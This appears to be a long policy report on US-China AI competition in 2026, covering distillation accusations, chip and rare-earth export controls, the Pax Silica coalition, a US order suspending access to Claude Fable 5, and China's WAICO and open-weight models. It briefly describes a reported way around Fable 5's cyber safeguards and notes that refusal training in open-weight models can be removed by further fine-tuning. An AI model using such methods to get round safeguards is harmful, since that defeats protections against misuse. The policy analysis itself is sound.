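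Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. The general accusation is more credible than this list. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar claims, and although they compete with the Chinese companies, they can see who queries their models and how often. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, a Chinese company was training on data from Fable 5 within three months of that model's release, despite the June restrictions.

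Beijing's two replies do not fit together well. The commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, but also said that distillation is a neutral technique used everywhere, including by American companies that distilled Chinese models. This is closer to defending the practice than denying it. The foreign ministry credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Chen and Li object that the American agencies published no evidence.

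The dispute also complicates joint safety testing. Thorough testing requires many questions, often designed to draw out a model's reasoning, and a company watching its servers could easily mistake this for distillation. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so Chinese testers with access to an American model might wonder whether they were seeing its real behaviour. In October the United States went further and told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Beijing objected strongly, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

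### China's counter-leverage

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. The H20 reversal followed in July.

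Beijing went further that October with a licensing system that closely resembled the American one. It was responding to a US decision in late September to extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Under the Chinese system, a foreign company would need China's permission to export a product from one country to another if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the product's value. China would review applications individually if they were connected with advanced chips or with AI that had potential military uses.

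When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended its new rules for a year and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China kept the licensing requirements from April, so it can still slow deliveries to particular industries. The extended truce expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the deadline for overseas data centres.

China can also refuse to buy. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over possible hidden security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20 and, in September, reportedly told the largest ones to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. This guaranteed customers for Huawei while its chips were still worse than Nvidia's, and it made American permission to sell less valuable.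 But it also left Chinese developers with less computing power than they could have bought.

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the November 2026 rule departed from the presidents' "important consensus" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". China had claimed the same kind of jurisdiction over rare earths a year earlier, which makes the complaint about jurisdiction less persuasive.

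### How well do the controls work?

Many restricted chips have reached China. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis now puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. The Colossus data center drew about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in 2025, so 1.5 gigawatts would be around a million chips, or fewer if many are newer and use more power. The two estimates cover different periods, and neither can be precise because smuggling is hidden. Even the lower estimates would be enough for several large training runs.

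China is nevertheless short of computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and Horinger shows what Huawei can build, not what China can do with smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. But Huawei's difficulty in producing chips is what one would expect if the controls on chipmaking tools are working.

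Chinese chips are nonetheless becoming more useful. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the technology news site TechNode. Handling live traffic means running a model, which is easier on weaker chips than training one. But it shows that engineers have adapted an important model's software to Huawei's hardware, which removes one reason for Chinese companies to prefer Nvidia. US controls probably sped up this work by giving Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to compete for.

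The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts the best open-weight models, which are now Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. According to Chen and Li, Chinese models were also four of the five most used in the first week of September on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Low prices may explain much of their popularity.

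Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be without the controls, so its size does not settle whether they work, though critics can argue that four years of restrictions have gained the United States less than a year. If the distillation accusation is right, Chinese developers stay close partly by learning from American models, and could fall further behind if American companies managed to stop them. Distillation also cannot easily take a developer past the model it copies. If the accusation is mostly wrong, Chinese developers have reached nearly the same level with much less hardware, and limits on chips matter less than US officials think.

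The controls appear to have reduced computing power in China more than the quality of its best models. Computing power also determines how many people can use a model and how many experiments a laboratory can run, so the shortage may matter more as AI systems take over more research. But the shortage is a poor reason to assume that China cannot build dangerous systems.

### Do the controls help or hurt dialogue?

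Supporters of the controls argue that they give Washington something to trade. China wants advanced chips, so the United States could offer more of them in return for safety commitments. Two trades in 2025 show that Washington can exchange looser controls for Chinese concessions. It allowed sales of the H20 when it wanted magnets, and suspended its rule on subsidiaries when China suspended its rare-earth rules. But both trades were about commerce and supply chains, and Beijing did not agree in either to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors. Once Washington has traded chips for magnets, it can no longer offer those chips for safety commitments, and the offer will be worth less as Huawei improves.

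The opposing argument is that controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. In the week of the distillation accusation, Bessent, whose department helped to write the chip rules, said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Chen and Li. That remark gives Chinese officials reason to be wary of American proposals to limit advanced AI. The 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation quickly turned to export controls, also support this argument.

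China's actions in 2026 support that claim less. After the September accusation, the foreign ministry called for closer cooperation on AI, and the two governments went ahead with planned talks later that month. Xi met Trump on the day the November rule took effect and asked for closer coordination on safety. Beijing seems willing to meet while it protests, at least when it also wants a trade truce. But continued meetings are weak evidence, because suspicion could make talks useless without ending them. Chinese officials might send diplomats instead of engineers, or agree to general principles but refuse to discuss how they test models.

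Better evidence would come from comparing what China does after different kinds of disputes. If controls make Beijing distrust safety talks in particular, it should send fewer specialists and share less technical detail after new chip rules than after an equally serious dispute over Taiwan. If it reacts the same way to both, the safety talks are suffering from bad relations in general. The bargaining argument would gain support if Washington offered to relax a specific control in return for a specific safety measure that Beijing had refused before, and Beijing accepted. Testimony from Chinese negotiators would be better still, but it may not appear for decades, as with much of the Soviet record.

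The February 2027 decisions on overseas data centres could provide early evidence. If Washington refuses most of the licences and Chinese specialists still discuss test methods and accidents, the containment argument will look weaker. If it grants them without asking for any concessions on safety in return, it will give up some of the bargaining power that supporters of the controls say it has.

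## Pax Silica and American AI exports to allies

The U.S. rules that keep advanced chips from China also affect how many chips other countries can buy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration ranked countries and rationed chips to most of them. By 2026 the Trump administration had reversed this policy and was marketing American AI to many of the same countries and recruiting them into a partnership called Pax Silica.

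### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. Officials wanted to stop chip smuggling through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States or with close allies. The rule set limits in total processing performance (TPP), which the White House converted into numbers of chips like Nvidia's H100.

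| Tier | Countries | What buyers could get |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Almost nothing |

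Under the basic cap, a whole country in the middle tier could buy only a quarter as many chips as the Colossus data centre held in March 2025, but the exceptions were generous. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, so most universities could buy what they needed. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The rule also rewarded better security by letting companies that met American standards for guarding their data centres apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Large American cloud companies could build in the middle tier under a single approval, as long as they kept at least half of their AI computing power at home and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

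It also offended friendly governments. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier, including Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week and announcing AI deals with governments in the middle tier.

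Washington has since negotiated with some large buyers one at a time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the November agreement allows exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips. Qatar's basic cap under the old rule would have been worth less than $2 billion at the price of the hardware in Colossus.

### Packages for export

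The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. It promotes "full-stack" packages, in which a team of companies supplies everything a foreign buyer needs to use AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each team to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming.

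An American company must lead each team, and no member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" such as China. Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind a closed model. A team can use a non-Chinese foreign open-weight model if an American company adapts and supports it. American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. That may be hard to achieve with chips made in Taiwan, but officials can approve a package that falls short. In exceptional cases, they can also let a foreign company provide the models or most of the hardware, but only for sales in its own country.

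American diplomats and trade officials present approved packages to foreign buyers. The companies behind them may also get faster export licence reviews and referrals to government lenders, although approval guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. The Commerce Department named the first 33 teams on 16 November 2026, when the program was already called the American SI Exports Program, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Since 30 November, companies have been able to seek support for single deals without offering all five layers.

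*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the government might simply approve deals that companies would make anyway. The first list is some evidence for this concern, because one of its 33 teams belongs to the software company Salesforce, which says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme would make more difference where a buyer is really choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier, and the call for proposals favours such markets.

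### What Pax Silica members sign

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had placed Israel and Singapore in its middle tier, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined Pax Silica in early 2026.

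The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and promises very little. Its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", and they say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text creates no secretariat, no list of controlled goods and no penalties. It does not mention China, but it objects to overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry.

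Ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories in total. ITIF counted 25 by August, and the totals may differ because only one includes the EU. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement in favour of AI growth.

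Taiwan, which makes almost all of the leading AI chips, endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. Most signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and signing alongside it would have given Beijing a reason to protest to each of them. The separate statement associates Taiwan with the coalition without making the signatories take a position on its status.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the coalition but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and ask why Canada and Mexico are missing. The membership has some logic, since the Netherlands has ASML, Chile and Argentina have lithium, and Panama has the canal. But these countries have little in common beyond having something American planners want, which may make it hard for them to agree on anything more demanding.

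### The fund and the Panama pilot

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this the government had spent. Even the full $250 million would be less than 4% of the hardware cost of Colossus, so it could pay for studies and small projects but not for an alternative to China's mineral refineries.

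The most concrete project is a cargo-tracking system that the State Department wants to test in Panama's ports. It would combine shipping records, manifests and customs declarations, use cryptography to show that nobody had altered them, and use AI to flag suspicious shipments. Approved shippers of chips and minerals would clear customs faster. If the pilot works, other Pax Silica countries could adopt the system. The department offered up to $50 million and closed applications on 20 August, but Bureaucracy Times had found no record of an award by 17 November.

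Such a system could make smuggling harder, but it depends on honest information at the start. Cryptography can show that a customs form is unchanged since someone filed it, but not that the form was true, so someone still has to inspect the shipment. Toshiba Machine lied on its licence application in the 1980s, and a perfectly preserved copy would have contained the same lie.

### Comparison with a binding regime

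Each Pax Silica member decides alone what to sell and to whom. This is a greater weakness than the lack of a treaty, because CoCom had no treaty either, but its members had common export control lists and vetoes. Even the looser Wassenaar Arrangement has common lists.

The members have taken a small step in CoCom's direction. On 15 November 2026, ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of their own national policies. The declaration still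 contains no list of products that all ten must control. No EU country signed it, including the Netherlands, whose export licences matter most for chipmaking machines.

Pax Silica is voluntary, and Washington may not need it to be binding. During the Cold War, the United States could seldom stop a Japanese company from selling a Japanese machine without Tokyo's help. Today the foreign direct product rule lets it restrict many foreign-made chips and tools under its own law, and American export rules apply to Pax Silica members and non-members alike.

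### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government showed its partners how quickly it could withdraw American AI. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American. Its older models stayed available.

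The government did not publish the order. Just Security concludes that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. American law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export order can apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sold chips or chipmaking tools to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one against all foreigners.

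The legal reasoning is open to question. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, but Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, that it had exposed only minor flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence against its account. Just Security adds that some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, though nobody outside the government could tell whether the government acted out of hostility to the company or because the model was unusually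 dangerous.

The Commerce Department lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" but left the ban on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the company had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's cyber abilities. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported. A foreign government could reasonably ask what would happen to its access if its interests differed from America's.

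The second Pax Silica summit took place while the Fable 5 order was in force. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported that on the first day, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, was promoting a shared international commitment on AI. The order made no distinction between Britain and China, although even the Diffusion Rule had done so. Membership of Pax Silica gave governments neither advance notice nor a right to object.

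Ten partners nevertheless joined that week, and the number of signatories had not fallen by August. This is weak evidence that allied governments were unconcerned, because signing a non-binding text commits them to almost nothing and they had probably decided to sign before 12 June. Foreign customers' purchases over the next few years will be better evidence. There are already some signs of damage. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but by September Anthropic was reportedly withholding its latest model from the institute. Asia Society suggests that the order may have pushed companies and national leaders to consider Chinese open-source models, which Washington cannot switch off.

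A government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly, and its allies would benefit if it did. Anthropic itself said it supported such a power, provided the law made the process transparent and fair. The order did so much harm to the American offer because the government had published no criteria for it, so buyers could not estimate how likely another order was.

### Safety rules or commercial dependence?

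These arrangements do little to spread rules on AI safety. The word "safety" does not appear in the *Pax Silica Declaration*. The export programme asks each team to describe its privacy and security measures and favours packages that follow American cybersecurity standards. Those standards help keep intruders out of an AI system, but they do not require anyone to test whether the model can help build a biological weapon or act against its operator's instructions. The published selection criteria do not mention such tests either. The security conditions in the Diffusion Rule were similarly limited, and mostly protected chips and model weights from theft.

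All the founders except Israel had joined an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024, so they had the expertise and could have included common tests or incident reports in the declaration. The working group on security and resilience proposed in San Francisco might take up such work. Another proposed group is on "pro-innovation" policy, which points towards lighter regulation.

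Foreign customers do get some safety protections in practice. A hospital abroad that uses a closed American model through the developer's service also gets the developer's safeguards. Anthropic, for example, kept data from Fable 5's users for 30 days to find and stop attempts to get around its restrictions. An open-weight model run on the hospital's own computers would come with no such monitoring. But the company can change its safeguards, and the customer's government has no say in them. That government also has to accept that a foreign company keeps its citizens' data.

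Some members of the coalition depend on the United States more than others. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials or chips that American companies cannot easily replace, so they could retaliate if Washington cut off their access to models. Countries that mainly buy AI, such as Costa Rica and Greece, have much less bargaining power. The export programme's packages could increase this dependence, because replacing one American layer is harder when the same team supplies the other four.

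### Room to deal with China

Neither declaration forbids trade with China. In December 2025 the State Department called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" and said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune. Some governments have also joined the rival, China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. The export programme excludes Chinese companies from its packages, but buyers may still use Huawei equipment or Chinese models elsewhere.

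Beijing does not accept this description. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The accusation is more accurate if it includes the American export rules behind the declarations, since the declarations alone do not blockade anything.

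Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as an "aligned" partner, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule took effect that put it among five countries with a high risk of passing chips to China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. The Trump administration had dropped the three tiers partly because they offended friendly countries, but it kept the power to downgrade countries individually. That threat matters most to governments such as Qatar's, which plan large data centres full of American chips. A Pax Silica member that buys few American chips can trade with China at much less risk.

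## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and open-weight models

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Any state may apply to join, whereas Washington chooses its partners in Pax Silica. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download without joining any organization. Together, WAICO and these models give countries outside the American coalition another source of AI and possibly of rules for it.

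### From proposal to agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

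Li proposed the organisation more than four months before the State Department launched Pax Silica, so it cannot have begun as a response to Pax Silica, although IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* suggests that it is one. The American coalition may still have given Beijing a reason to move faster.

Reports give the number of founders as either 29 or 28. The official figure is 29, and Asia Times seems to have reached 28 by counting only China's partners. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) supports this, since it lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, which makes 28 without China.

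Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), so at least 37 have now signed. The table compares the WAICO signatories named in official notices and press reports with the 24 members Pax Silica had after its June summit.

| Region | WAICO founders include | Joined WAICO on 30–31 July | Pax Silica |
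|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | – | Kazakhstan |
| East and South Asia | China, Pakistan | – | India, Japan, South Korea |
| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia | Brunei, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore |
| Middle East | Oman | Iran | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | – |
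| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | Britain, European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, United States |
| Oceania | – | – | Australia |

### The one country in both

Kazakhstan is the only country that has signed up to both the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and Pax Silica. Khodjaev's *Second Table, Same Ceiling* (2026) checked all 29 WAICO founders against the signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* and of the separate American statement on AI growth, and found no other match. None of WAICO's eight later signatories belongs to Pax Silica. According to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), Kazakhstan was still the only overlap on 7 September.

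The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for Kazakhstan in Washington on 25 June and in Shanghai three weeks later. The government has long tried to stay on good terms with competing powers. The ministry that prepared the WAICO agreement expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences, according to Elgeldina in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

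It may have been too optimistic. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the State Department drafted a letter warning that Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership of competing initiatives. The department had not publicly adopted that position by late August. Enforcing it would be awkward, because Kazakhstan supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators in 2025. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said in January that minerals and chipmaking raise "different levels of sensitivity", which would allow more leeway to a country that mostly sells minerals.

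The two blocs are less separate than their small overlap suggests. Uzbekistan, a WAICO founder, reportedly discussed data centres with an American commerce official five weeks before it signed, though the only source is one Uzbek news outlet. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that South-East Asian countries can still deal with both sides. American export rules do not follow the membership lists either. The November chip rule treats five countries as likely routes to China. Three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, helped to found WAICO, but another, Singapore, belongs to Pax Silica.

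### What members agree to

WAICO has a more formal structure than Pax Silica but places few obligations on its members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes include wider access to AI, a "non-discriminatory" environment for developing it, and joint work on its risks. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI, and is supposed to match countries that need technology with countries that supply it, align national rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development and support talks at the United Nations.

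Members' clearest duty is to pay a yearly contribution. The amount depends on a country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may also reflect the country's wealth. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if its members approve and the money does not distort its aims. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle its debts. Kazakhstan's published summary mentions no duty to share data, open up computing power or buy particular products, according to The Times of Central Asia.

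The organisation has two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. The Council needs at least two-thirds of its members present to meet, and it tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can carry a decision. With 29 members, a meeting needs 20, and if all 20 vote, a decision needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is just under two-thirds. Magliveras's account mentions no veto for China, so the other members could outvote it.

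The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so at first two of the three members could hold a meeting, and if one abstained, the other could decide alone. No government appears to have announced a ratification by early December 2026, so the agreement is probably not yet in force. Some countries need their parliaments' consent to join. Myanmar's government, for example, asked for it in July, according to Khodjaev.

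Unlike the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the agreement explicitly promotes safe AI. But it assigns no one to test models, and membership does not require reporting accidents. Khodjaev found no mandate for independent verification in either coalition. The agreement lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up one for verification later, but members have not promised to admit inspectors.

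### Why open weights suit a country short of chips

AI developers need chips to train a model and more chips to run it for customers, and China's developers are short of chips for both. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, so the company can gain millions of foreign users without supplying the chips to serve them. For example, a cloud provider in Brazil can buy American chips, download a Chinese model and sell access to Brazilian businesses. The November rule on remote access would not appear to stop this, because the computing power goes to Brazilian customers, not a Chinese company.

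Publishing a model's weights also brings in free labour. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Outsiders adapt a model to new languages, find its faults and work out how to run it more cheaply. Their work is especially valuable to a laboratory that lacks the chips to run as many experiments as its American rivals. Most Chinese laboratories now publish their weights, and even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has released the weights of some of its main ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

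Open weights get past export controls because American rules do not cover Chinese model weights hosted on servers outside the United States. The rules restrict the hardware used to build models and, in June 2026, briefly restricted access to two closed models. Luong concludes that openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite their lack of computing power. The controls may therefore have encouraged the strategy that now competes with American exports, though foreign buyers would have chosen cheap models anyway.

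Users still need chips of their own. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A university in a poor country could not easily run it and would probably have to rent it from a cloud company, which could withdraw the service. Smaller models, including some in Alibaba's Qwen family, fit on an ordinary laptop but are less capable.

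### How widely people use them

Longpre and colleagues reported in late 2025 that Chinese developers had narrowly overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese models had about 17% of downloads over the previous year and American models about 16%. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models from the Qwen family, the largest such group on Hugging Face. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts Qwen's total downloads at close to one billion by August.

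Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company's software may download the same file hundreds of times, while a bank may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. The number of derivatives is better evidence that developers are working with the models, though many derivatives are probably small experiments that nobody uses. Still, the figures are consistent with one another, and American companies are also turning to Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they do so because the models are cheaper and, since Kimi K3, about as good as domestic ones. In August, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, which compares models' performance, behind two versions of Claude.

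### What publication does to governance

Washington could order Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply when someone runs the model privately. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples of the forbidden answers, at a small fraction of the original training cost. China could therefore agree with the United States to restrict a dangerous capability and still have no control over versions altered abroad.

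The same lack of control also protects users, because neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off a hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers. A government that worries more about losing access than about misuse may reasonably prefer the open model, even though it must then provide its own safeguards.

Open weights make one part of the rivalry easier to manage, because American researchers can test a published Chinese model as thoroughly as they like, without asking Beijing or wondering whether the developer has altered the answers. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with closed American models. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best weights, the United States would lose its best way of finding out what Chinese AI can do.

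### Limits from both capitals

In 2026 officials in Washington considered keeping Chinese models out, while officials in Beijing considered keeping the best ones in.

The US Commerce Department drafted rules on Chinese open models as early as summer 2025 and considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* and Axios. Kimi K3 revived the idea. Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, debated for weeks how far to go. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off for the time being after an outcry in Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source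 pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The administration then tried to treat the models' openness and their origin as separate issues. In late July it defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of distilling an American model (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration's August framework for reviewing powerful models does not restrict open models after release and leaves the use of Chinese models to separate negotiations.

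A full ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can already download the weights, as Uko points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. Officials could more easily pressure the businesses that host or buy the models. A source close to the government described that approach to Axios as "slower and more durable" than a ban. It would rely on purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public criticism of companies that use Chinese models. October's instruction to civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI fits this approach.

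China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Companies could still export other listed technologies if they followed the rules.

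The draft covers putting restricted models on servers abroad but not access through a developer's own online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This makes sense for security, because a company can monitor or close an online account but cannot take back weights. It makes less sense for a country short of chips, because if Chinese companies could serve foreigners only through their own online services, every foreign question would use Chinese computing power.

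Beijing seems to want to approve open releases rather than end them. On 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models and license them abroad. The announcement came six days after the draft appeared, which suggests that officials wanted to calm foreign users. But a registration system also allows Beijing to block releases.

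### An open forum or a Chinese instrument?

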